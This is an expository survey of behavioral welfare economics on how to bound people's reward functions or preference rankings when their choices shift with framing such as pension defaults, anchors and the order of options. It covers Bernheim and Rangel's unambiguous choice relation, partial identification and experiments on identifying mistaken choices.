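# Partial identification of reward functions from choices that change with the frame

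## Why do contradictory choices leave a set of reward functions?

Economists usually infer what a person wants from what the person chooses. Somebody who takes tea when coffee is also available presumably likes tea better, and after enough choices of this kind an observer can rank all the drinks. Economists call this method revealed preference, and much of their reasoning about welfare rests on it. It works only if the ranking stays the same when only the presentation of the options changes. But people often stick with whichever box is already ticked, or take the item at the top of a list and choose differently once somebody reorders the list. No single ranking then fits all of their choices, and the observer has the harder task of working out which rankings are still possible and under what assumptions.

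### A pension plan with two defaults

A new employee can join a company's pension plan or stay out. These are the employee's two options, where an option is something a person can choose, described only by what matters to that person's welfare. The employer can make the plan opt-in, so that an employee who does nothing stays out, or opt-out, so that an employee who does nothing joins. This default is a frame, meaning a feature of the choice situation that can change the choice but that the analyst assumes does not change how good the options are. Bernheim and Rangel (2008) call a frame an "ancillary condition" in *Beyond Revealed Preference*.

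A reward function assigns each option a number for how good it is for the chooser. The term comes from machine learning; economists say "utility". A ranking gives only the order of the options, not the sizes of the differences. If joining is worth 10 to one employee and 5 to another, and staying out is worth 4 to both, the two employees have different reward functions but the same ranking.

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, analysed the records of a large American health care and insurance firm that switched its plan from opt-in to opt-out in April 1998. The share of new employees who joined was 49.1 percent under opt-in and 85.9 percent under opt-out. Under both designs, the employer contributed half of whatever the employee paid in, up to 6 percent of salary.

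If every employee chose what was best for her, the default made no difference to what was best, and the people hired before and after the switch were alike (they were similar in age, sex, race and pay), then the two percentages should match. They differ by 36.8 points, so at least that share of employees would have joined under one default and stayed out under the other. Choosing x over y under one frame and y over x under another is a choice reversal. Each employee met only one default, so the reversals are inferred from comparing the groups rather than observed in individuals. Goldin and Reck adapt bounds that the econometrician Charles Manski developed for incomplete data to calculate, from the two percentages, limits on how many employees really prefer to join.

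Redescribing the options can remove the contradiction. If "joining by default" and "joining by one's own act" count as different options, nobody has reversed a choice. But Bernheim and Rangel point out that if the description of an option included every feature of the situation, each option would be available in exactly one situation, and we could learn nothing from past choices about other situations. To decide which features belong to the option, they suggest asking what would stay the same if somebody else chose on the person's behalf. A car's colour stays the same whoever picks the car, so it belongs to the option, while the moment at which the person makes up her mind does not carry over, so it belongs to the frame.

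Frames are not always easy to distinguish from information. An employee might read the opt-out default as advice from the employer, in which case the default carries information and is not purely a frame. Goldin and Reck doubt that this happened at the firm they studied. If employees had taken the default as advice, those whom the firm had not enrolled automatically would have moved their contributions to the new default rate, and they did not. This is decent evidence, though it concerns how much people saved and not whether they joined.

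### The identified set

The identified set contains all the reward functions, or all the rankings, compatible with the data and the stated assumptions. If it has exactly one member, the analyst has point identification. If it has several members but excludes some candidates, the analyst has partial identification. If it is empty, the data and the assumptions cannot both be right.

These ideas come from econometrics, where they apply to any unknown quantity. In the 1920s and 1930s, Corrado Gini and Ragnar Frisch produced the earliest examples by working out limits for the slope of a regression line when the measurements contain errors. Manski turned such calculations into a systematic programme from 1989 on. In *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, Molinari (2020) explains that an analyst in this tradition first asks which values could have produced the observed data under almost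 no assumptions, then adds assumptions and reports how each one changes the set. The aim is to show readers how much of the answer came from the data and how much from the assumptions, not to reach a single value, though that may happen. Molinari also recalls Koopmans and Reiersøl's 1950 warning against choosing assumptions because they happen to deliver a unique answer.

A larger sample would still leave a set of reward functions. Molinari distinguishes statistical inference, which concerns how well a finite sample represents the whole population, from identification, which concerns what an analyst could learn even if she knew the whole population's behaviour exactly. Data on a million more employees hired under opt-out would give the share who join to within about a tenth of a percentage point, but would not show what any of those employees would have done under opt-in.

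The same thing can happen with one person. Benkert and Netzer (2015), in *Informational Requirements of Nudging*, describe somebody who chooses among options a, b, c and d, which she always meets in alphabetical order. She takes the first available option that is one of her two true favourites. If neither is available, she picks the better of what remains. Suppose she behaves exactly as if she ranked the options a, c, b, d. Her true ranking could be either a, c, b, d or c, a, b, d. In the second case she likes c better than a, but she stops at a whenever it is available. Both rankings would still fit however many times an observer watched her make the same choices. To shrink the set, the observer needs a stronger assumption or a different kind of observation, though some new kinds of observation would not help.

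### Three options and two frames

Each person in the pension data appears under only one frame. The logic is easier to follow in a smaller example, where one person appears under both frames.

There are three options, a, b and c. Under frame 1 all of the person's choices fit the ranking a over b over c. Under frame 2 they all fit c over a over b. So from the full menu she takes a under frame 1 and c under frame 2. Offered only a and b, she takes a both times. Offered a and c, or b and c, she reverses. Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, give the pattern a political form: asked twice to rank three parties, a voter once answers Centre, Right, Left and once Left, Centre, Right. (Here a is Centre, b is Right and c is Left.)

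Now assume what revealed preference normally assumes, that every choice maximises one reward function u and that u does not depend on the frame. The choices under frame 1 require

u(a) > u(b) > u(c),

and the choices under frame 2 require

u(c) > u(a) > u(b).

The first line makes u(a) larger than u(c) and the second makes it smaller, so no three numbers can satisfy both. Checking the rankings gives the same result. Leaving ties aside, three options allow six rankings. Frame 1 excludes all but abc (a over b over c), and frame 2 excludes all but cab. No ranking fits both frames, so the identified set is empty. More generally, as Rubinstein and Salant note, behaviour fits the standard assumption only if the person displays the same ranking every time.

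An empty identified set is a sign that an assumption is false, not that the result is extremely precise. Kédagni, Li and Mourifié (2020), in *Discordant Relaxations of Misspecified Models*, studied how analysts who miss this sign can be misled. In many economic models the exact identified set is hard to compute, so researchers compute a larger set that contains it. This is a cautious substitute if the model is correct. But suppose the data on one group of people imply that some quantity is at least 0.6, and the data on another group imply that it is at most 0.4. No value satisfies both restrictions. Kédagni and colleagues prove that a researcher who uses suitably weighted averages of such restrictions can then obtain any single value between 0.4 and 0.6, and the result will look like point identification. Two researchers with the same data and the same model can therefore obtain different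 values without noticing that the model has failed.

With three options, using the choices from only one frame can mislead an analyst. Each frame yields exactly one ranking, but c is at the bottom in frame 1 and at the top in frame 2.

### What to give up

Since the standard assumption fails, some part of it has to go. There are three main ways to weaken it.

An analyst can count only the comparisons that hold in every frame and leave the rest open. Bernheim and Rangel do this with their unambiguous choice relation P*, which ranks x above y when the person never chooses y from a menu that contains x.

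She can instead assume that a known mechanism distorts choice, and write it as a distortion function. For each true ranking and each frame, this function gives the ranking the person will act on. Rubinstein and Salant suppose that their voter makes only small errors, which can swap only parties that are next to each other in his true ranking.

Or she can allow for errors without saying where they come from, and look for the ranking that comes closest to the observed choices. A simple measure of closeness is the number of observed choices that contradict the ranking.

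Applied to the same choices, these assumptions leave different rankings standing. (The last two rows take it that the person met every menu equally often within each frame.)

| Assumption | Rankings that remain |
|---|---|
| One reward function, maximised under every frame | none |
| Only comparisons on which both frames agree count | abc, acb, cab |
| Errors swap only neighbours in the true ranking | acb |
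| Best fit, more choices observed under frame 1 | abc |
| Best fit, more choices observed under frame 2 | cab |

The small-errors assumption leads to acb, a ranking the person displayed under neither frame. It is one swap away from each of the rankings she did display, and every other candidate would require a larger error than the assumption permits. The best fit, however, is the ranking from whichever frame supplied more of the observed choices. If both frames supplied equal numbers, abc, acb and cab tie.

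The second row depends on the assumption that agreement between the frames is a reliable sign of a hidden true ranking, which Bernheim and Rangel do not assume. They think choices deserve respect because they are the person's choices, whether or not anything lies behind them. They would conclude only that a is better than b and that the person's choices give no clear guidance about c. Someone who does believe in a hidden ranking must also assume that two frames never mislead in the same direction.

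More observations under the same two frames would not show which of these assumptions is right. *Salvaging Falsified Instrumental Variable Models* (2018) makes this point for econometric models in general. When the data refute a model, one can relax its assumptions just enough that the identified set is no longer empty, but there may be several ways to do this, and one cannot tell from the data alone which relaxed model is true.

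Kédagni and colleagues propose taking every smallest relaxation that restores consistency and reporting all the values that at least one of them allows. If the smallest relaxation means disregarding one whole frame, the three-option example yields the rankings abc and cab. Both put a above b, so that conclusion holds whichever frame is disregarded. But neither is acb, the ranking that the small-errors assumption singles out. So although the procedure is designed to be cautious, its result still depends on which parts of the model the analyst is willing to drop.

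### Ambiguity without contradiction

The conflict between frames is only part of the reason that many reward functions remain. Suppose the person had displayed the ranking abc under both frames. The standard assumption would then leave a single ranking but still infinitely many reward functions, since any three numbers in descending order fit. These functions can imply different choices when there is risk. Suppose a, b and c are worth 3, 2 and 0, and the person maximises expected reward. She will take b for certain over a coin flip between a and c, because the flip is worth 1.5 on average. If a is worth 10 instead, the flip is worth 5 on average and she will take it. Riskless choices among a, b and c could not distinguish the two cases.

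Even a single ranking that fits every choice may not reflect a person's welfare. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, imagine somebody who consistently chooses so as to minimise his own well-being. One ranking fits all his choices, but it ranks the options in reverse order of his well-being. Nobody supposes that many people are like this, but the example shows that we can't infer anything about welfare from consistency alone, without an assumption that connects the two.

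Goldin and Reck give a more ordinary example. People choose between a smaller sum now and a larger sum later, and one or the other is the default. Some people accept the default. Others ignore it but give too much weight to the present, so they take the smaller sum under either default. This second group are consistent choosers, people who would choose the same option under every frame studied, but some of them would be better off with the larger sum. Varying the default cannot expose a bias that is equally strong under both defaults. Goldin and Reck therefore state as an assumption that consistent choosers choose what they prefer, and they rely on it to infer these people's preferences from their choices.

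## Which comparisons survive every frame?

The most cautious way to treat conflicting choices is to keep only the comparisons on which they never conflict. In the three-option example, only "a over b" survives. Bernheim and Rangel turned this idea into a general theory of welfare, with two relations that replace ordinary revealed preference.

### Two relations built from choices

They describe a choice situation by a menu X, the set of available options, and a frame d, and call the pair (X, d) a generalized choice situation. A choice correspondence C gives the options the person is willing to take in each situation. Usually C(X, d) contains one option, but it contains several if she would be content with any of them. G is the collection of situations whose choices the analyst accepts as guidance about welfare. The frames that appear in G are the admitted frames. In the three-option example,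 we assume G includes both frames.

The two relations are:

x R′ y if, for every (X, d) in G with x and y in X, y ∈ C(X, d) implies x ∈ C(X, d).

x P* y if, for every (X, d) in G with x and y in X, y ∉ C(X, d).

The relation x R′ y is the counterpart of "x is at least as good as y". It holds if, when both are available, the person is never willing to take y unless she is also willing to take x. The relation x P* y is the counterpart of "x is better than y", and it holds if she is never willing to take y when x is available. If her choices fit one ranking and ignore the frame, both relations reduce to the ordinary ones.

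P* requires more than the strict part of R′, which Bernheim and Rangel call P′. x P′ y holds if, when both are available, she sometimes takes x but not y and otherwise is willing to take both or neither. Suppose she takes a from {a, b}, b from {b, c} and c from {a, c}, but is willing to take any of the three from {a, b, c}. Then a P′ b, b P′ c and c P′ a, and this cycle is useless as advice. P* contains none of these comparisons, because she is willing to take every option from the full menu.

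### Gaps but no cycles

A relation is transitive if "x over y" and "y over z" always bring "x over z" with them. P* can fail this test. Bernheim and Rangel show it with an example that has no frames at all, only four menus:

| Menu | Choice |
|---|---|
| a, b | a |
| b, c | b |
| a, c | c |
| a, b, c | a |

She never takes b when a is available, so a P* b. She never takes c when b is available, so b P* c. But she takes c from one menu that contains a, and a from another that contains c, so P* does not rank a and c.

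P* has no cycles, however oddly the person behaves. Suppose there were a cycle, with a P* b, b P* c and c P* a, and the person were offered all three options. She couldn't choose b because a is available, c because b is available, or a because c is available. But she has to choose something, so the cycle is impossible. The same argument works for a cycle of any length. Bernheim and Rangel prove the slightly stronger result that a chain of R′ comparisons that includes at least one P* comparison cannot lead back to its starting point. So if a planner reads R′ as "no worse than" and P* as "better than", a series of swaps she approves can't end where it began if at least one of them is a strict improvement.

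The argument depends on the menu that contains every option in the circle. Bernheim and Rangel therefore assume that every finite menu appears in G under at least one frame, and that the person always chooses something. Without the last row of the table, the other choices would give a P* b, b P* c and c P* a, so every option in the full menu would be worse than another. Ten options make 1,013 menus of two or more, and no real data set is likely to cover them all. In practice, analysts have to fill in the missing choices with a model of the person's behaviour, which Bernheim and Rangel allow.

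Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, independently developed a very similar framework called choice with frames. Their relation puts x above y if the person chooses x from the two-option menu {x, y} under every frame. Since it ignores larger menus, it ranks at least as many pairs as P*, but applied to the table it would contain a cycle. Cycles cannot occur if the person follows a single ranking within each frame, which is the case they study most closely.

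### Never overruling a choice

Bernheim and Rangel prove that any relation that ranks more pairs than P* must sometimes rank an available option above the one chosen.

An option is maximal in a menu under a relation if the relation ranks nothing else in the menu above it. A relation is consistent with choice if everything the person takes from a menu, under any admitted frame, is maximal in that menu. A relation that ranks nothing passes this test trivially. P* passes it too, because if she takes y from a menu, no x in that menu can satisfy x P* y. The theorem is that P* contains every comparison in any other relation that passes.

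To prove this, suppose a rival relation puts x above y and P* does not. Then in some admitted situation both were available and the person chose y. The rival relation ranks y as inferior to x, so it overrules that choice.

An option can be maximal in a menu even if the person never takes it from that menu. Bernheim and Rangel defend this with a case loosely modelled on an experiment by Iyengar and Lepper. A shopper takes strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but takes nothing when thirty flavours are on display. P* leaves open whether taking nothing is best for her when there are thirty flavours, since she chose it, or whether strawberry is best, since she chose it over each alternative when the decision was easier.

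If the analyst never overrules a choice, no policy can count as an improvement on what the person chose under an admitted frame. Take an employee who stays out of the pension plan under opt-in and joins under opt-out. If G includes both defaults, the analyst can't say that either one makes her better off than the other. When value is measured in money, the result is an interval. Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, supposes that someone would accept anything from $3 to $5 for an object, depending on the frame. Owning the object is then worth at least $3 and at most $5 to her, and he does not try to narrow that range.

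### Agreement among frame-specific selves

In the three-option example the person follows one ranking under each frame, and she meets every menu under both frames. Here P* has a simpler description. Suppose that under each frame d she maximises a reward function u_d, and that every menu occurs under every frame. Bernheim and Rangel prove that

x P* y if and only if u_d(x) > u_d(y) for every admitted frame d.

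One can picture a separate self for each frame, with P* as the comparisons on which all the selves agree. If every self ranks x above y, none of them will choose y when x is available, so x P* y. Conversely, if x P* y, each self must choose x from {x, y}, and so ranks x above y. This converse requires every menu to occur under every frame, because a self that never chose from {x, y} could rank y higher without its choices revealing it.

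The condition fails in the study of impatience, where economists most often appeal to agreement among selves. In the standard model, a person gives full weight to present benefits and multiplies all later ones by a factor β below 1, on top of an ordinary discount factor δ for each period of delay. The frame is the sequence of decisions by which she chooses a stream of benefits. Not every sequence is possible for every menu, since a person can't decide tomorrow what to consume today.

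Bernheim and Rangel work out P* for this model. One stream ranks above another if its value, discounted by βδ for each period of delay, exceeds the other's value as the person sees it in the first period. Take periods of a day, β = 0.95, and δ so close to 1 that we can ignore it. Choosing today between one unit of benefit now and b units in thirty days, she takes the later benefit if b is above 1.05. But P* ranks the later benefit higher only if b is above 4.66, because 0.95 to the thirtieth power is about 0.215. The threshold is higher under P* because some sequences of decisions tempt her each day with a slightly earlier and smaller benefit. If she foresees that she would give in, she takes the single unit at once, and P* counts that choice too. Bernheim and Rangel accept that their criterion may then be usable for evaluating short-term procrastination but not saving for retirement.

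### Every ranking that respects P*, or one frame that is right?

So far nothing has required a hidden ranking behind the choices. We can obtain an identified set by assuming that one exists and agrees with every comparison in P*. In the three-option example, P* contains only a P* b, so the rankings abc, acb and cab remain. The reward functions that remain are those with u(a) > u(b), whatever value they give to c.

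The person displayed acb under neither frame. To drop it, an analyst has to assume that one of the two frames shows her true ranking, although he doesn't know which one. This assumption shrinks the identified set to abc and cab.

Assuming that one frame is right is stronger than assuming only that the ranking respects P*, and it can change the conclusions. If one frame is right, c is either the best option or the worst. Suppose the analyst learns from another source that c is better than b. Only the ranking cab fits, so he concludes that c is also better than a. If the ranking need only respect P*, acb is still possible, and a may be the best option.

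The two assumptions coincide when two frames disagree about a single pair of options. When they disagree about two or more pairs, at least one ranking between the two always respects P* without being revealed by either frame. Salant and Rubinstein describe an extreme case, a person who chooses the best available option when in a good mood and the worst when in a bad one. With options x, y and z, the moods yield the rankings xyz and zyx, which disagree about every pair. P* is therefore empty and all six rankings remain possible, including two that put y first, though she doesn't choose y from the full menu in either mood. If we assume that one of the moods reveals her true ranking, only two rankings remain. With five options, P* would leave 120 rankings, and assuming that one mood is right would still leave two.

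Whether the rankings in between deserve to be there depends on how the frames work. If one frame confuses the person and the other does not, there is little reason to consider acb. But each frame might instead draw attention to some of her real reasons, say to price under frame 1 and to quality under frame 2. Suppose the reward functions that she maximises, with values for a, b and c in that order, are

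u1 = (2, 1, 0) and u2 = (1, 0, 2).

The average of the two frames' reward functions, u1 and u2, is (1.5, 0.5, 1), which gives the ranking acb that neither frame revealed. With weight w on u1 and 1 − w on u2, the values of a, b and c are (1 + w, w, 2 − 2w). The mixture ranks the options cab when w is below one third, acb when w is between one third and two thirds, and abc when w is above two thirds. Every mixture keeps a above b, because both reward functions do.

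Green and Hojman (2007), in *Choice, Rationality and Welfare Measurement*, base a rival criterion on compromises of roughly this kind. In their model a person holds several conflicting rankings, and her choice from a menu is a compromise among them. The analyst infers these rankings from her choices. Usually more than one collection of rankings would explain the same choices, so Green and Hojman characterise all such collections and use them to bound how much a change helps or harms her.

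Bernheim and Rangel describe the criterion as unanimity among the rankings she holds, and object that it need not match standard welfare economics even when the person is perfectly consistent. For example, if the ranking xyz has a weight of two thirds, zyx has a weight of one third, and the majority decides, she chooses from every menu exactly as if xyz were her only ranking. P* then puts x over y over z, even though the two rankings behind her choices disagree on every pair. We cannot determine from her behaviour whether she holds both rankings or only xyz.

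Green and Hojman (2015), in *Monotonic Aggregation of Preferences and the Rationalization of Choice Functions*, prove that almost any rule in a broad class of voting rules can produce any pattern of choices, given the right weights. Without some restriction, hardly any behaviour could count against a model that combines a person's rankings by such a rule. But if the person holds only two rankings over three options, the model rules out circular choices, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

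Admitting another frame can remove comparisons from P* but never add any. This is unusual in partial identification, where more data normally shrink the identified set or leave it unchanged. If the person displayed bca under a third frame, P* would be empty and all six rankings would be possible again. The identified set can grow because the assumption changes along with the data. An analyst who relies only on agreement among all admitted frames assumes less with three frames than with two, because agreement among three is harder to get. An analyst who assumes that one of the frames is right also assumes less, because there are three candidates instead of two.

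### An anchoring example

With a continuous range of frames, P* can still be easy to calculate. Bernheim and Rangel take the case of an anchor, such as an arbitrary number mentioned before the choice, which shifts how much a person will pay for something. Under any one anchor her choices are perfectly consistent. She consumes amounts y and z of two goods, and under anchor d she maximises

U(y, z | d) = u(y) + d v(z),

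where d lies between a lowest value d_L and a highest value d_H. By the theorem about selves, one bundle beats another under P* if it has the higher U at every d. It is enough to check d_L and d_H, because the difference between the two bundles' values is a straight line in d. If it is positive at both ends, it is positive throughout.

As a numerical example, suppose u and v are square-root functions, d runs from 1 to 2, and she has $20 to divide between the goods, which each cost $1 a unit. Under the lowest anchor she buys 10 units of each. Under the highest she buys 4 of y and 16 of z. Every split with between 10 and 16 units of z is her choice under some anchor, so P* ranks none of these splits above another, but it excludes the rest. For instance, buying 16 of y and 4 of z is worse than the even split under both extreme anchors (6 against 6.32 at d = 1, and 8 against 9.49 at d = 2). If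 the anchor could move d only from 1 to 1.1, the undecided range would run only from 10 to about 10.95 units of z. Bernheim and Rangel prove in general that their criterion approaches the standard one as the anomalies become small.

If one of the anchors is right, the true reward function is u + dv for some d from 1 to 2. An average of two such functions has the same form, so mixing them adds nothing new. Mixing produced a new ranking in the three-option example because there were only two frames, with none between them. Even here, though, P* permits rankings that no single anchor produces. For example, the product of the lowest-anchor and highest-anchor values gives one such ranking and respects every comparison in P*.

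### A definition of welfare or evidence about it

Bernheim and Rangel define welfare by choice itself, so they do not claim that there is a true reward function. Under their definition, a utility function can summarise and predict behaviour, but it can't settle a conflict among choices because it only restates them. So if P* does not rank a and c, there is no further fact for the analyst to find.

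Bernheim later revised some of his earlier positions but kept P*. He now thinks people probably combine the many aspects of their experience into an overall judgement only when a choice or a question requires it. He also argues that only P* satisfies a few simple properties that any reasonable welfare criterion should have. If he is right about how people judge, the three rankings in the identified set are candidates for a true ranking that may not exist.

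For a reader who believes in a hidden ranking, a gap in P* is a missing comparison that logic can sometimes supply. In the four-menu example, P* ranks a over b and b over c but leaves a and c unranked. Rankings are transitive, so only abc fits both comparisons, and the analyst has point identification. But this overrules the person's choice of c when offered only a and c. Bernheim and Rangel would count both a and c as acceptable choices from that menu.

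The comparisons that P* does include become less secure on this reading, since the admitted frames might all mislead in the same direction. Rubinstein and Salant imagine somebody who receives the files of two candidates, A and B, in alphabetical order and chooses A only because A's file is on top. If the files always arrive in that order, then A P* B. This correctly summarizes his choices but doesn't show which candidate he would think better if he read the files.

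Dalton and Ghosal (2011), in *Behavioral Decisions and Welfare*, give a case in which varying the frame would not expose the mistake. Drinking adds 1 to a person's welfare and being drunk subtracts 2. He takes his state of mind as given when he decides, so drinking looks better by 1 whether he is sober or drunk. He always drinks and ends up at −1, when he could have had 0. If the analyst treats the state of mind as a frame, P* ranks drinking above not drinking. Dalton and Ghosal instead treat it as part of what matters for welfare. They show that Bernheim and Rangel's ranking matches their own when people who ignore such feedback make the same choices as people who take it into account. They also show that the two groups typically choose differently.

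P* can also omit information that the choices contain about a hidden ranking. Salant and Rubinstein describe a person with limited attention, who notices the options in a fixed order, considers only the first n, and takes the one she likes best. The number n is the frame. P* then puts a above b only if she prefers a to b and notices a earlier. Preference and attention enter P* in the same way, so nobody could tell from P* which was which. If she notices the options in order from least to most preferred, P* is empty, even though she has a complete ranking.

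Nor does she have a separate self, with its own ranking, for each frame. Suppose she notices x, then y, then z, but likes z best and x least. If she considers only the first two options she notices, she takes y from the full menu and z from {y, z}, and no single ranking fits both choices. An observer who records n and knows that she chooses in this way can still recover both the order in which she notices the options and her preferences. Her choices from pairs reveal the order when she considers one option and her preferences when she considers both. The observer can also check that she chooses in this way, because Salant and Rubinstein give three conditions on her choices that together hold exactly when her behaviour fits the procedure.

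## Which frames should count as evidence?

P* and any identified set built on it depend on which frames the analyst admits. Before computing P*, the analyst has to decide which features of a choice situation are frames, and then which of those frames to trust.

### Frame or attribute?

Bernheim and Rangel count a feature as an attribute of the option, not a frame, if it would stay the same whoever made the choice. This delegation test has a practical purpose, because a planner who must choose on a person's behalf can use that person's choices as guidance only if both are choosing among the same things.

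Their main example concerns the time of choice. Let x give someone 100 units of benefit on Friday, and let y give her 110 units on Saturday. She takes y if she chooses on Thursday, but x if she chooses on Friday. If we count the time of choice as an attribute of the options, she has not reversed a choice, because "x, chosen by her on Thursday" and "x, chosen by her on Friday" are different options. But the planner can only give her "x, chosen by the planner", which she has never taken or refused, so her choices no longer help him.

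If we left the chooser out of the description and wrote only "x, chosen on Friday", a planner who copied her choices would give her y if he happened to decide on Thursday and x if on Friday. Bernheim and Rangel observe that nobody who works on such reversals adopts this standard. They treat the time of choice as a frame and accept that her two choices conflict. They do not treat hunger as a frame, and would instead describe an option by what the person eats in each state of hunger.

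At the extreme, every circumstance counts as an attribute of the options, and no two choices can conflict. If the default can matter to the employee who reverses her pension choice when the default changes, her welfare has four values, one for each combination of default and outcome. Her choices show that staying out has the higher value under opt-in and that joining has the higher value under opt-out. Adding 100 to both values under opt-out would leave her choices unchanged, so they can't show which default is better for her. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bernheim, 2008) points out that letting her choose the default would not help, because that choice is a third situation with values of its own.

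The same difficulty can arise when a person's choices are perfectly consistent. Bernheim considers someone whose well-being from choosing x is

f(x) − α × [highest g in the menu − g(x)],

where f is how much he enjoys an option, g is how virtuous it is, and the second term is his guilt at not choosing the most virtuous option available. Say that salad has f = 2 and g = 1, cake has f = 5 and g = 0, and α = 10. Offered both, he takes the salad, because the cake would leave him at 5 − 10 = −5. A canteen that served only cake would leave him at 5, better off than with the salad he always chooses. With α this large he always avoids guilt, so his choices reveal only g and his well-being depends only on f.

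The delegation test avoids this problem by keeping guilt out of the description of the options, since guilt depends on who chooses. The drawback is that this leaves out a real part of how people feel. Bernheim himself thinks that temptation, regret and anticipation affect well-being, and that one could therefore object to assuming a narrow description of the options.

Naik and Reck (2024), in *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, define a frame more directly, as a feature that can change what a person chooses but never changes her true ranking. This is clearer, but it assumes that a true ranking exists and gives an analyst no way to recognise a frame. Bernheim and Rangel's test doesn't require a true ranking. They expect analysts to disagree about which features are frames, and claim only that their method works whichever features an analyst chooses.

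### What another frame costs

Admitting another frame can remove comparisons from P* but cannot add any, as the three-option example illustrated. To prove this in general, let G be a collection of admitted situations, and let G′ contain all of G and perhaps more. Suppose x P* y holds for G′. Then the person never chooses y from a menu that contains x in any situation in G′. Every situation in G is also in G′, so x P* y holds for G too. A ranking that respects all the comparisons from G therefore also respects those from G′, so the set of rankings that respect P* can only grow or stay the same as frames are added.

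An example with four options shows how fast the identified set can grow as the analyst admits frames one at a time. Under each frame, the person follows the same ranking on every menu.

| Ranking under the newly admitted frame | Comparisons in P* | Rankings that respect P* |
|---|---|---|
| abcd | 6 | 1 |
| bacd | 5 | 2 |
| abdc | 4 | 4 |
| dcba | 0 | 24 |

The second frame removes only the comparison between a and b, and the third removes only the one between c and d. The four remaining comparisons put a and b above c and d. The last frame, dcba, contradicts all four, so every possible ranking of the options is back in the set, even though the other three frames agree on those comparisons. Of the four frames, dcba is the only one whose exclusion would restore them.

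The exclusion matters less if the analyst assumes, as Naik and Reck do, that one of the frames shows the true ranking. The set then contains four rankings if dcba is included and three if it is not.

Bernheim and Rangel recognise that if an analyst admitted every conceivable situation, conflicts between choices might leave P* nearly useless. They suggest excluding situations that confuse or manipulate the person. But excluding too many situations can make P* contradict itself. If no admitted situation offers both a and b, then trivially she never takes b when a is available and never takes a when b is available, so by the definition of P* each is better than the other. They prevent this by requiring that every finite menu appear under at least one admitted frame.

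Wrongly excluding a frame is also a worse mistake than wrongly admitting one. Suppose the true ranking respects P* when the analyst admits exactly the right frames. If he also admits an unsuitable frame, the set of rankings that respect P* may grow, but it still contains the true one. Excluding a good frame may remove the true ranking from the set. In the four-option case, if dcba is the true ranking and he excludes the frame that shows it, all four remaining rankings put a and b above c and d.

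In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) also consider it worse to reject a sound choice than to miss a bad one, but for different reasons. An analyst can combine several tests, so one may catch a bad choice that another misses. And if excluding a choice will justify overruling what someone freely chose, the evidence for excluding it should be strong.

### Did the person understand the options?

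The most common reason to exclude a frame is that the person misunderstood what she was choosing. *Framing, Information, and Welfare* (Caplin and Martin, 2020) recounts an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman in which participants chose between two lotteries whose prizes depended on the colour of a marble. In one version, both lotteries had the same colours with the same chances, and one lottery paid at least as much as the other for every colour. All 88 participants chose that lottery. The other version merged colours with equal prizes, which left the chance of each sum unchanged, but a green marble now lost $10 in the better lottery and won $30 in the worse one. In this version, 58 percent of 124 participants chose the worse lottery. Excluding the second frame seems safe, because presumably nobody wanted worse chances of the same kinds of prize.

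Health insurance provides a similar case outside the laboratory. Some employers offer plans that cost more than another plan they offer, no matter what care the employee needs. Caplin and Martin report that when Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor described deductibles in plain language to participants in an experiment, the share who picked such a plan fell from 48 to 18 percent.

In many policy questions no option is plainly worse than another, and economists instead treat one frame as correct. Chetty, Looney and Kroft use choices made when a tax is salient, and Allcott and Taubinsky use choices made with full information. Bernheim and colleagues cite both among the studies that exclude choices because the person misunderstood something important. Suppose a shopper buys a lamp when the shelf label shows $10 and the till adds a $1 tax, but doesn't buy it when the label shows $11. If both choices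 count as evidence, P* does not rank buying the lamp at $11 against not buying it. If only the choice under the $11 label counts, not buying it is better, but that conclusion depends on whether the analyst chose the right frame.

The frame that looks clearer may not be the right one. Caplin and Martin imagine a cheap health plan and an expensive one. The cheap plan is the better buy when both plans offer the same doctors, but sometimes the expensive plan offers better ones. The shares who choose the cheap plan are:

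| Description | Same doctors | Expensive plan has better doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 80% | 20% |
| Plain language | 90% | 70% |

People choose with less information about the doctors under the plain description than under the normal one. We can reproduce the plain description's figures by partly scrambling the choices made under the normal description. If about 97 percent of those who chose the cheap plan keep it and about 63 percent of those who chose the expensive plan switch to the cheap one, in both cases without regard to the doctors, the shares become 90 and 70 percent. Caplin and Martin therefore conclude that the normal description serves people better, even though plain language seems to help if we look only at the first column.

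Bernheim and colleagues, adapting a framework from Bernheim and Taubinsky, treat a choice as bad enough to exclude if it is improvable, meaning that a planner with the same information, full knowledge of the person's objectives and perfect powers of calculation would have chosen differently. People can choose badly because they misunderstand the options, pursue the wrong objective, or fail to find the option that serves their objective best. Bernheim and colleagues doubt that evidence could ever prove an objective wrong. If someone knows everything about the health effects of sugary drinks and still thinks the pleasure is worth it, no further fact would refute her. Arguments that people give too little weight to health usually turn out to be claims that they overlook or misjudge the consequences.

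Bernheim and colleagues then compared three ways of detecting improvable choices, in experiments with more than 4,000 participants. In the main task, people chose between a sure sum and a chance of winning $30. The sure sum was $1 above the gamble's average value in about half of the choices and $1 below it in the rest, so somebody who cared only about averages would take it about half the time. To test understanding, the experimenters had people fill in a table of the chances and prizes, and 11 percent of the tables contained mistakes. People whose tables were correct took the sure sum 75 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for those whose tables were wrong. Excluding the misunderstood choices would therefore not remove the evidence of caution.

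This test also misses some bad choices. Bernheim and colleagues gave people parallel tasks without risk, in which they had to calculate the fixed sum each option was worth. Each task had an objectively right answer, and a substantial share of the wrong answers came from people who had filled in the tables correctly.

The other two methods count more choices as possible errors. One treats low confidence in a choice as a sign of error. But when the experimenters asked people why they lacked confidence, many said only that they didn't know whether they would be lucky, or that the options seemed about equally good. The other method checks for the same pattern in the riskless tasks. If people avoid the calculated sum there as they avoid the gamble, the caution in both may be a mistake. The pattern did appear, but largely because people mistook the riskless tasks for gambles. Little of it remained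 among those who understood that there was no risk.

Applied to the same experiments, the riskless comparison would exclude cautious choices as errors, while the low-confidence method would exclude incautious ones. Bernheim and colleagues conclude that neither method, in its present form, can fill the gaps left by the test of understanding.

### Letting people correct themselves

An analyst can also leave the judgement to the person. If she sees two of her conflicting choices side by side and decides that one was a mistake, the analyst can exclude that choice on her authority. Adding her revised choice while keeping the old ones isn't enough, because admitting another situation as evidence never restores a comparison.

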